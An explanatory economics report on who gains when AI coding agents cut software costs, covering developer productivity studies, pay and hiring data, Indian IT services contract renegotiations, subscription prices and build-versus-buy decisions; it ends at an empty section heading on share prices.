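The leading laboratories also use stronger models than they sell, which is an exception to the idea that everyone can buy the same tools. This matters if a laboratory uses its unreleased model to compete with ordinary software firms, but it does not affect competition among those firms, since none of them has the model.

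By the end of the earlier example, the scheduling market had seven firms, each with a cost of $40 per customer, a price of $60 and no economic profit. Suppose a laboratory enters with an unreleased model that lowers its own cost to $20 per customer. It spends the same $400,000 a year on its product as each of the other firms, and it serves 40,000 customers, which leaves room for only five of the seven. The price stays at $60 because the remaining firms need that much to break even, so customers gain nothing from the laboratory's better technology. The laboratory makes a profit of $1.2 million a year.

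The laboratory's advantage lasts only until firms can buy an equally good model from it or a competitor. Holding a model back also means giving up sales, because a laboratory can run only a limited number of businesses itself but can sell a model to firms in every industry. Customers who have to wait may switch to a competitor that has released something better. Leading models arrive every couple of months, so a laboratory can't hold back its best one for long without risking the revenue that pays for the next.

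That could change if laboratories use their private models mainly to build better models. Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus as a plan to do this. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to improve AI. In the amended filing, Anthropic says it may "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If each private model shortens the time needed to build the next, the gap between the models a laboratory uses and the ones it sells could grow, and so could its advantage in any market it chose to enter. But several laboratories are trying to do this, so a laboratory could pull ahead of software firms without pulling ahead of other laboratories.

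## Do developers gain from working faster?

In the earlier example, the tool supplier got only about 7 percent of the value of a developer's extra work. The developer will get a share of the rest only if the extra code turns into software that somebody wants and her employer can't easily find someone else to do the same work for less.

### From code to finished software

Much of the extra code never becomes finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on which tools they used. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; supervised agents, which work while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and return a pull request.

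Developers often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and subtracted the paired developer's percentage change in output from the adopter's. The two groups followed the same trend in the weeks before adoption. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect.

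The main figures come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. Autocomplete raised commits (saved sets of code changes, usually smaller than pull requests) by 36 percent. Supervised agents added another 109 percent and autonomous agents 34 percent, for a total increase of about 180 percent. The combined effect was much larger for lines of code and much smaller for published software.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the earlier level |
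|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with more effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor G and effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

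[θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. For that increase, the formula gives 1.5 times as many files, 1.3 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10.

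With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10 percent. The researchers chose the two values to fit these same results, so the close match is weak evidence for the model. But the model offers a reason why supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, twice as much as autocomplete did. Supervised agents also help developers assemble commits and pull requests, so developers do fewer of the later stages unaided.

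Publishing more software doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet apps released in 2025 attracted about as many ratings in their first three months as those released in 2024. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome browser extensions kept falling.

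The data cannot distinguish between two explanations for this. Many of the extra apps may be poor, because their makers still have to test and polish them by hand. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for the same users' limited time and attention. Better agents could solve the first problem but would make the second worse, since each new app would mostly take users from another.

The researchers also doubt that users found apps that suited them better. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent during 2025. But monthly releases had at least doubled by April 2026, so the number of apps that found a small audience may well have grown even though their share fell.

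The headline figure of 180 percent probably overstates the gain for full-time professionals. It averages percentage changes, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter. The study also leaves out most software that firms write for themselves or for business customers. Because the paired developers come from the previous year, the estimated effect of the tools also includes anything else that made coders more active in the meantime.

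### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes later reversed did not rise.

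Only part of the doubling can be tied to developers' use of AI. Their output rose about 1.5-fold after they started using the tools, after adjusting for whatever affected everyone in the same month. The rest of the increase reached all the developers at once in early 2026, and may have come from better models and automated reviewers or from something unrelated to AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

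The company's total pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share of reversals held steady, which makes a sudden drop in quality unlikely but would not reveal code slowly becoming harder to maintain.

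Developers at this company did not gain free time by working faster. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside working hours rose from 7 to 11 percent.

### The 2025 slowdown and what METR has found since

In early 2025, a METR experiment found that AI made 16 experienced developers 19 percent slower, though the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The experiment used the tools available that spring and is now mainly of historical interest.

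METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. As before, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The original developers now finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones in 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the study for the same reason.

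In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick to do but not worth much. Even the lower figures may be too high, since the developers in the first experiment overestimated how much AI helped them.

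The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats that answer as weak evidence, but if it is even roughly right, many developers gain from the tools because the work is easier or more pleasant, whether or not their pay changes.

### Why pay can lag behind output

Employers pay developers what it takes to hire and keep them, which may have little to do with how much each one produces. In a competitive labour market, a firm keeps hiring as long as the next developer adds more value than she costs. Pay therefore tends towards

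hourly wage = price of output × output per hour.

Few firms sell features one at a time, so "price" here means what one more feature or repair is worth to the employer. If a developer finishes twice as many features but each is worth half as much, the formula gives the same wage as before. If each is worth less than half as much, it gives a lower wage.

Suppose a firm employs ten developers, who each finish one feature a month. The best feature on its list is worth $24,000, and each one after that is worth $1,000 less than the one before. The tenth developer adds a feature worth $15,000, so the firm would pay at most $15,000 a month to keep her.

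With coding agents, each developer finishes two features a month. The tenth developer now adds the nineteenth and twentieth features on the list, worth $6,000 and $5,000. The value of the team's monthly output has risen from $195,000 to $290,000, but the value of the tenth developer's work has dropped from $15,000 to $11,000. If pay stays at $15,000, the firm will keep only nine developers. It will keep all ten only if pay falls to $11,000.

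The argument depends on the firm's list of useful work staying the same. That assumption is reasonable over a few months but less so over several years, because cheaper development makes new projects worthwhile and competitors' new features create more work. Whether pay falls depends on whether firms come up with valuable projects faster than agents can help build them.

The example also assumes a fixed number of developers. If coding agents let more people write useful software, developers' pay will come under more pressure. There were signs of this at the company that He and colleagues studied, where managers increased their output by 86 percent after adopting AI, more than any group of engineers.

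A developer who is unusually good with agents can still earn more, because other employers will bid for her. But if her extra output comes only from a tool that every developer can use, her advantage will be as short-lived as the first adopter's in the booking-software market.

Freelancers may lose income from working faster sooner than employees do. One who charges $100 an hour for a 20-hour job earns $2,000. If an agent cuts the job to ten hours, she earns $1,000 unless she raises her rate. She could charge a fixed price of $2,000 instead, but a competitor with the same agent can offer to do the job for $1,500. An employee's salary doesn't drop just because a job took less time.

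### More developers or fewer?

The number of developer jobs depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. If every developer's output doubles and the price of software halves, the wage formula gives the same pay as before, so only the number of jobs can change.

Let ε be the elasticity of demand, which means that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about ε percent. Halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each developer produces twice as much, so the number of developers changes by a factor of

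2^ε / 2 = 2^(ε − 1).

With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by about 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by about 29 percent. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. If output per developer rose by only 30 percent, in line with the figure for releases, and prices fell to match, employment would rise by 14 percent with the higher elasticity or fall by 12 percent with the lower one.

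These results also require firms to pass on the whole saving. Suppose development is a firm's only cost and it passes on half of the saving, so its price falls by 25 percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by only 54 percent, and employment falls by 23 percent. Competition that leaves software firms with no extra profit can therefore protect their developers' jobs.

Employment of software developers in the United States has risen so far. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counts 2.5 million in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Output per developer grew by 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 3.9 percent over the previous two decades, but total software output, adjusted for price changes, grew by about 9.3 percent a year.

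Bessen, an economist at Boston University, concludes that demand for software is elastic enough for employment to grow. His figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. He calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so output can grow faster than productivity only if the number of developers is growing. And customers might have bought more software for reasons other than price, such as rising incomes or new uses for AI. The flat usage in the app stores suggests that consumers, at least, don't use much more software just because more is available.

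Bessen accepts that demand could eventually be satisfied, as it was for cloth. Mechanization made cloth much cheaper in the nineteenth century, and for decades people bought so much more of it that textile employment grew. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted, so further price cuts no longer raised sales by much, and productivity gains reduced employment.

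### Pay and hiring so far

Demand for developers is recovering from a slump that AI did not start. Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that software job postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. American software postings rose by almost 15 percent between February 2025, when Claude Code appeared, and the summer of 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 percent. 中财网's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026) reports these figures from the job site Indeed and adds that software postings were still about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

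Most of the new openings are for senior developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20 percent fall in employment among young developers. Duprey's *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (2026), a summary of another Indeed report, covers the American occupations most exposed to AI. The entry-level share of postings in those occupations fell from 29 percent in 2021 to 10 percent in 2026, according to the summary, while the senior share rose from 22 to 47 percent.

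Duprey's explanation is that one experienced engineer with AI can now supervise work that used to need a small team of juniors. A less likely explanation is that juniors are worse at using the tools. Duprey and his colleagues found that AI raised output by 27 percent among junior engineers and 42 percent among senior ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

Advertised pay in the most exposed occupations has risen by about 46 percent since the start of 2021, compared with 25 percent in the least exposed. Part of that increase comes from a shift in hiring toward more senior jobs. Suppose entry-level jobs pay $80,000, mid-level jobs $120,000 and senior jobs $170,000. Even if pay at each level stayed the same, the change in the mix of postings from 2021 to 2026 would raise average advertised pay from about $119,000 to about $140,000, or 17 percent.

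Senior workers do seem to have gained, though. Since 2021, advertised pay for senior jobs has risen by 45 percent in exposed occupations and by 28 percent in less exposed ones. But this gap reflects everything that affected pay over that period, not just AI. Indeed's economists estimate that pay in exposed occupations has risen by an extra 5.7 percent since ChatGPT's release, or 2.4 percent after adjusting for seniority.

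Indeed's 2.4 percent comes to $360 a month for a developer who costs $15,000 a month. By April 2026, the company with the doubling target was spending an average of $856 a month on Claude Code per developer who wrote pull requests. The comparison is rough, because Indeed's figure covers many occupations and the $856 comes from one company, but it suggests that tool suppliers have gained more from each developer's extra output than the developer has.

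Broader pay figures don't show a large gain either. The average American developer earned about $148,000 in 2025, only slightly more than in 2021, according to Lemire's *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026). 财新网's *稳就业｜AI时代，程序员转型进行时* (2026) reports that newer kinds of software and algorithm jobs in China pay an average of 456,000 yuan a year, 1.6 times the pay of traditional programmers. Some of that difference is probably due to who holds the newer jobs, since those people may have earned more anyway.

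Economists at the investment firm Apollo reached the opposite conclusion from Indeed's, finding that since 2023, pay after inflation had grown 6.7 percentage points more slowly in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. They found no clear effect on the number of jobs. But only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) quotes the economist Ben Zipperer, who considers this too few to be convincing. Zipperer adds that firms may spend what they save on software on other kinds of workers. That would raise those workers' pay, so developers would seem to be falling behind even if AI had not reduced their own pay.

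The evidence on freelancers is less direct. Hiring Lab (2026), Indeed's research group, found that advertised hourly pay rose by 1.7 percent in the year to early 2026, while advertised salaries rose by 2.9 percent. This fits the idea that people who sell their time by the hour have less protection, but the figures cover all occupations, and hourly employees are not freelancers.

The history of two office jobs suggests why developers' pay could rise or fall. Over the past 40 years, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell by 32 percent while their pay rose by 39 percent. The number of inventory clerks grew by 175 percent while their pay fell by 13 percent. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost their routine work and kept the parts that needed expertise, whereas inventory clerks lost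 the parts that needed expertise, so more people could do their job.

Senior developers currently look more like the accounting clerks, because agents write much of the code while experienced people decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. If agents get better at those decisions too, senior developers could end up like the inventory clerks.

For now, employers are making experienced developers scarcer by hiring so few beginners. Indeed's chief executive calls this a "vicious cycle", Duprey reports. A firm that pays to train a beginner can lose her to a competitor as soon as she is useful, so each firm would rather leave the training to others. If they all do, experienced developers will be able to bargain for more of the gain, until agents can do their work as well.

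## What do customers do when their suppliers' costs fall?

A freelancer who charges by the hour loses income when a coding agent shortens the job. India's IT services industry, which has annual revenue of $315 billion, has the same problem. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and their competitors write and maintain software for other companies and have traditionally billed for their engineers' hours.

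Clients of India's IT services firms know that AI has reduced the work, and many want a lower bill. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized provider, told Reuters that clients were demanding the same work for 25 to 30 percent less (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts as clients demand more*, August 2026). Mohit Joshi, who runs Tech Mahindra, told analysts that rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis. He called some of this competition irrational. Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

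Whether the promises are reckless depends on what the percentages mean. If the rivals mean that engineers will get 80 percent more done per hour, each job will take 44 percent fewer hours, a smaller saving than Intercom reported after nine months. If they mean 80 percent fewer hours per job, output per hour has to rise fivefold. In both cases, the supplier with the most optimistic forecast tends to win the contract, and the client gets the low price. If the gains don't arrive, the supplier takes the loss, which economists call the winner's curse.

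### Four ways to split a saving

Suppose a supplier spends 10,000 hours a year maintaining a retailer's software. Each hour costs the supplier $40, and it charges the retailer $50. The retailer pays $500,000 a year, which leaves the supplier $100,000, just a normal return for its owners. Coding agents then cut the job to 6,000 hours but add $20,000 a year in tool fees, so the supplier's annual cost falls by $140,000, from $400,000 to $260,000.

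Under an hourly contract, the retailer now pays for 6,000 hours and saves $200,000, which is more than the supplier saved, so working faster leaves the supplier worse off. The supplier has little reason to use the agents unless it can raise its rate or sell the spare hours to someone else, or it expects to lose the client otherwise.

With a fixed price, the supplier keeps the whole $140,000 until the contract ends.

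An outcome-based contract ties the fee to results. The retailer might pay $400,000, plus $100,000 if the supplier fixes every urgent fault within a day. A supplier that meets the target keeps the saving, just as it would with a fixed price. If careless use of agents makes it miss the target, it doesn't get the extra $100,000. The contract moves some risk onto the supplier, but the retailer shares in the saving only if it also bargains for a lower fee.

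A shared-savings contract might give each side half of the savings, or $70,000. For that to work, the retailer has to know what the job costs the supplier. If the supplier can persuade the retailer that the cost fell only to $300,000, the retailer gets $50,000.

| Contract | Retailer pays | Supplier has left | Retailer's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | $500,000 | $100,000 | – | – |
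| Hourly | $300,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | −$60,000 |
| Fixed price | $500,000 | $240,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Outcome-based, target met | $500,000 | $240,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Shared savings, half each | $430,000 | $170,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Cognizant signed a shared-savings deal with Daimler Truck in February 2026, according to people who told Reuters about its terms. HCLTech accepted much more risk in a 2025 contract to manage cloud computing for the German utility E.ON. HCLTech gets no payment for the first year, and its later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results.

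Outcome-based pricing has spread furthest where results are easy to count. TCS's chief executive said about 80 percent of the company's contracts for finance, human resources and other business services now use it. Elsewhere the change is slower. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said in the company's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026) that it would take a while to change how clients buy services they have bought for years. Accenture finds it easier to stop charging by headcount when it sells something new.

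The type of contract matters much less at renewal. If other suppliers have the same agents, any of them can do the retailer's job for $260,000 plus a normal return of $100,000. Competition then brings the bill down to $360,000 under any of the four contracts, a cut of 28 percent. An hourly supplier would charge that amount by raising its rate from $50 to $60 and billing for 6,000 hours. Hourly rates can therefore rise while the price of finished work falls, so rates alone can wrongly suggest that clients are paying more.

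### Clients who won't wait

A retailer with three years left on its fixed-price contract would give up $420,000 by waiting for renewal. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that some clients now ask to renegotiate before then. They ask for price cuts of 25 to 30 percent, more work for the same money, or a share of the productivity gains. Sridhar Mantha, an executive who runs a generative-AI services business, told Dhruvaraj that AI changes over months while contracts change over years.

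A supplier with a signed contract could refuse to lower its price. But the client can offer a longer contract or extra work in return, or threaten to leave when the term ends. There is some evidence of such trades. Jones (2026) reports in *1H26 ISG Index Recap* that large companies are moving work from many suppliers to a few, in bigger and longer deals designed to cut costs. However, executives told Reuters that contracts were getting shorter, so the trend may differ between kinds of work.

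An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Dhruvaraj that early renegotiation was becoming more common but was not yet widespread, and that most of it involved large companies with experienced purchasing departments. ISG, the advisory firm where Jones works, counted 19 percent fewer restructured contracts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and their value fell by 24 percent, according to BizTech Reports' *Global technology services market surges to new AI-fueled high* (2026). The count predates the summer's reports and may miss informal concessions, but it doesn't suggest a rush to reopen contracts.

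The bank Nomura estimates that AI-led price cuts will reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3 to 4 percent in the fiscal year ending March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). This is much less than the 25 to 30 percent discounts clients demand, partly because clients often got 15 to 25 percent off at renewal before AI. Nomura puts their savings now at 25 to 40 percent, so only 10 to 15 percentage points of the discount are new.

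Most contracts also don't come up for renewal in any one year. If they last four years on average, a quarter come up each year, and an extra 10 to 15 points off that quarter lowers total revenue by 2.5 to 3.75 percent. This rough calculation is close to Nomura's estimate. It also suggests that the 25 to 30 percent discount Persistent's clients want is partly an ordinary renewal discount with a new justification.

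Nomura expects pricing pressure on Indian IT firms to start easing within two or three quarters, because much of the industry's work has already been through one round of cuts. *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (webindia123, 2026) reports that another broker, Systematix, thinks the pressure could get worse as models improve. A second round of cuts probably depends on how much the agents improve before the next renewals.

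### Steady margins and fast-growing rivals

The median operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) at India's large IT companies was about 16.3 percent in the quarter to June 2026, even though suppliers' profits might be expected to shrink if clients are taking the savings. The figure comes from a report by the broker Anand Rathi, summarised in ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026).

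A supplier's profit can fall even if its margin stays the same. Take a supplier with revenue of $100 million and costs of $84 million. If its prices and costs both fall by 25 percent, revenue is $75 million, costs are $63 million and the margin is still 16 percent. But profit drops from $16 million to $12 million, and clients save $25 million, which is more than the $21 million fall in the supplier's costs. The supplier would need a third more work to make the same profit as before.

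The rupee's fall of about 3.3 percent also helped margins, because these companies earn dollars and pay most of their engineers in rupees. Anand Rathi says AI-led price cuts, competition and pay rises put downward pressure on margins.

Accenture, which competes with the Indian companies, reported a slightly higher operating margin of 17 percent for the quarter to May because it spent a smaller share of revenue on sales and marketing. Its gross margin was 32.8 percent, compared with 32.9 percent a year earlier. At the start of the year, analysts at the investment bank William Blair expected AI to raise IT services companies' margins by making their work more efficient. If AI has made Accenture's work cheaper, clients or employees seem to have received the benefit.

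Smaller companies are growing much faster than large ones. From April to June, revenue grew by 16 percent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized providers, and by 1 to 3 percent at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. If Persistent had given every client 25 percent off, it would have needed 55 percent more work to grow by 16 percent, so most clients probably haven't got the discount they asked for yet.

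Ishwarbharath B and colleagues attribute the shift partly to AI. A huge workforce used to win contracts, but it matters less when agents do more of the work. Smaller firms have also won business by sending in senior people quickly and pricing flexibly. These advantages are real for now, but it seems easier for a large competitor to copy them than it was for a small firm to build a workforce of several hundred thousand.

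Brokers generally expect new work to make up for lower prices. CLSA thinks this could happen by the 2030 fiscal year and has seen no sign of a major contraction in large deals or in big companies' IT services budgets, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). AI projects already bring in about a tenth of revenue at TCS and Infosys. Cognizant says it used AI to rebuild a transport-management system for the logistics company Odyssey at a net saving of 37 percent. Jobs like that may go ahead only because they have become cheaper.

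A forecast four years out is mostly guesswork. Even if it proves right, suppliers could recover their revenue while clients kept the savings. Sweet says clients' budgets haven't been growing and that they are spending the money differently. A client with a fixed budget gains by getting more work for the same money, which reduces neither its spending nor the supplier's revenue.

Some clients also use AI to bring work in-house, in which case the supplier loses the job altogether rather than lowering its price. Since the clients are businesses too, they may keep the savings. Truck buyers, for example, will get some of Daimler Truck's share only if competition among truck makers forces prices down.

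### KPMG's own audit

The international umbrella organisation of KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to hire another firm, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. The audit fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025.

AI may have had little to do with the lower fee. KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew them well enough to work faster. KPMG's new finance chief was a long-time audit partner who knew what an audit involves. The threat to leave might have been enough on its own. The fee was also probably in sterling, so the 14 percent fall would also include a change in the exchange rate.

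Nobody knows what KPMG would have paid for its audit if AI had never come up, and the press rarely reports on clients who ask for a discount and don't get one. A survey from Ideagen Audit Analytics found that average audit fees rose in every European country but one in the year it covered. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would need fee data from many companies whose auditors adopted it at different times.

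KPMG has a different view of AI when it is selling audits. It told the Financial Times that AI systems add costs and will probably affect audits mainly by improving their quality.

### Subscription prices are still rising

Prices should fall more slowly for packaged software than for services. Coding agents mostly reduce the fixed cost of building a product, and when fixed costs fell in the scheduling market, the price stayed the same until new firms entered.

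American data show no general fall in application software prices. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) tracks what publishers receive for this software. In May 2026 it was 12.6 percent higher than a year earlier but only 1.7 percent higher than two years earlier. The index fell 7 percent in the single month of May 2025 and rose 9.5 percent in January 2026, so the measured change depends heavily on which months are compared. The average for January to May is steadier, and it rose 1.1 percent in 2025 and 4.5 percent in 2026.

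| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Application software, commodity index | January–May 2025 to January–May 2026 | +4.5% |
| Application software, industry index | December 2025 to April 2026 | +7.8% |
| All software except games, industry index | December 2025 to April 2026 | −2.0% |

The last two rows come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026). The small fall in the broader index is the only hint of cheaper software in the official figures, and four months is too short to conclude much from it.

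Buyers of software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet, report steeper price increases. Vertice's *SaaS inflation rate* (2026) gives a record 16.4 percent for June, 12.7 percent for August and a preliminary 14.3 percent for September. Vertice sells a service that helps companies negotiate these prices, so high figures help its business. Still, its figures would have to be badly wrong for subscription prices to be falling.

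Some of the increase may pay for AI features that customers didn't ask for. In The ITAM Review's *Would you like AI with that*, a buyer complains that nearly every renewal comes with an AI add-in. Others describe forced upgrades and sudden price rises. Features that use a lot of computing also raise suppliers' running costs. Prices can therefore rise even as development gets cheaper, though customers who never use the new features get little for their money.

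When a vendor's costs fall, it keeps the whole gain as profit unless customers bargain for a share, and few try, according to Jayanand Sagar, who co-founded a data company. He spoke to Grant Gross for *AI is altering the economics of software development* (2026), an article in the magazine CIO. Sagar suggests checking a vendor's delivery record before renewing a contract. If new features are arriving faster and the bill hasn't changed, the customer has something to bargain with.

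Customers who ask for lower prices don't always get them. Some clients of ProSense.Digital, a custom software developer, have requested price cuts of 20 to 30 percent because they assume Claude Code does most of the work. Its founder refuses, saying that clients pay for judgement and accountability and that AI tools cost money too. She may be right about what her clients value, but that protects her prices only as long as competitors with equally good judgement don't charge less.

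Yoni Michael, the technology chief of an AI startup, expects customers to get better terms, bundles and faster delivery before they get lower subscription prices. These benefits could be worth a lot. Customers who get a feature in two weeks instead of six can use it for an extra month, but that gain wouldn't show up in a price index.

### Building instead of buying

Customers can also use coding agents to write their own replacements for software they buy. Retool (2026) surveyed 817 of its customers and other software builders and found that 35 percent of teams had replaced at least one subscription product with something they built. Retool sells tools for building internal software, so its respondents were already inclined to build. *The Build-vs-Buy Shift* (Ellison, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's 2026 survey on AI, 32 percent of organisations had chosen to build with coding agents instead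 of buying software.

Both figures count companies, not products. If 100 companies each had 50 subscriptions and 35 of the companies replaced one, vendors would lose 0.7 percent of the subscriptions.

Surveys about particular products suggest that companies are replacing few large ones. *The Hidden Moat* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a February survey of 152 IT decision makers by the research firm ETR. In most categories of software, 50 to 70 percent reported no meaningful change of vendor. Companies that did change usually switched to another subscription product. When a company dropped a product completely, AI replaced it in 26 percent of cases, and some of those replacements were presumably AI products bought from other vendors.

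Software vendors were also keeping most of their recurring revenue from existing customers in early 2026, when average gross retention was about 90 percent or better, according to Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped*. In accounting, *Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding* (Gaetano, 2026) found that homemade apps had changed firms' relations with their vendors but had little effect on the market so far. More replacements may be coming. Over half the executives in a survey reported in CRN Asia's *CIOs signal rising tech spend and deeper shift to enterprise AI* expected to swap some commercial software for AI-generated tools, though they may find this difficult to do.

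The scheduling market shows why buying usually wins. By the end of that example, each vendor spent $400,000 a year on its product and $40 on each customer, and charged $60. Suppose a large company needs n subscriptions and could build and run an equally good product at the same cost. Building is cheaper only if

400,000 + 40n < 60n,

so the company would need more than 20,000 subscriptions, as many as a vendor's entire customer base. A vendor divides the cost of its product among all its customers, and a company that builds for itself pays the whole amount.

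But if vendors had kept their savings and left the price at $110, any company with more than about 5,700 subscriptions would save money by building its own software. The threat to build can therefore hold prices down even if hardly anyone builds. The threat is more credible from customers who need only part of a product. If a company could maintain the few features it uses for $40,000 a year, building would be cheaper than buying at $60 from 2,000 subscriptions up. This fits Retool's finding that internal admin tools and simple workflow automations are the products most at risk.

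Harmonic, a company that helps investors find startups, used Retool to replace a product that cost $20,000 a year. At $15,000 a month for a developer, the fee would pay for about half a day of her time each week. If the replacement needs more attention than that, Harmonic would have done better to keep paying, and that is before counting Retool's own fee. (Harmonic's main complaint was slow support, so it may have been happy to pay more.)

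Upkeep is the cost buyers are most likely to underestimate. Someone has to repair the software when a connected system changes, apply security fixes, and keep up with new regulations. Kirkpatrick argues that customers pay vendors largely to take over this work, and that copying the visible part of a product is easy by comparison. dri.es' *The software business after code scarcity* similarly predicts that customers may pay less for what an application does without paying any less for someone to run it. Kirkpatrick writes advice for software vendors, and the other piece comes from someone whose business runs customers' software, so neither source is neutral.

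Security is another reason for buyers to be cautious. George Manuelian of the security company RapidFort told Gross that teams were shipping AI-generated code that relied on outdated or vulnerable open-source components. Sixty percent of respondents to Retool's survey had built software without their IT department's oversight in the past year, so there may be nobody checking the code at many companies. Agents can do more of the upkeep and security work as they improve, but someone at the company still has to be responsible if the payroll system stops working.

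A company faces switching costs whether it builds its own software or buys from a rival vendor. If it replaces its customer database, it has to move years of records, reconnect other systems and retrain its sales staff, however cheap the code was. In ETR's survey, two-thirds of respondents reported no meaningful change of vendor for this kind of software. Change was more common in data analysis, where AI assistants accounted for more of it than ordinary switches between vendors did.

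### Who gets the lower price first

Large clients also get discounts before small ones partly because of switching costs. In the maintenance example, competitors offered to do the retailer's $500,000 job for $360,000. If changing supplier would cost the retailer the equivalent of $100,000 a year, its current supplier can charge up to $460,000 and keep the work, so the retailer gets only 8 percent off.

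A client ten times as large would get rival offers of $3.6 million for its $5 million contract. Its switching costs would be higher, but probably not ten times as high, because much of the work of choosing a supplier and handing over to it is the same for a big contract as for a small one. If switching cost the client $400,000 a year, its current supplier could charge at most $4 million, which would save the client 20 percent.

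Large clients are also more likely to have engineers who use the same agents and can tell how many hours a job should take. These clients are harder to mislead in a shared-savings deal, and they can do some of the work themselves instead of buying it. Having a good alternative matters more than size, though. The consultancy that bargained down its Cursor renewal had only 800 licences, but it could move its developers to another tool.

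A client can leave its supplier without breaking a contract only at renewal, so two companies with the same supplier and the same bargaining power may get their discounts years apart. A small business on a standard subscription may wait even longer. Freshworks, for example, was competing on cost for new customers while raising prices for existing ones. A small business may therefore get a lower price soonest by switching to another vendor, where it would be a new customer.

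## How have investors valued software firms since coding agents spread?

Many software shares fell steeply in early 2026. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so its price can drop sharply even in a year when the company earns as much as ever. An investor who expects software prices to fall can sell a vendor's shares immediately, even if small businesses may wait years for cheaper software.

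### What a shorter advantage does to a share price

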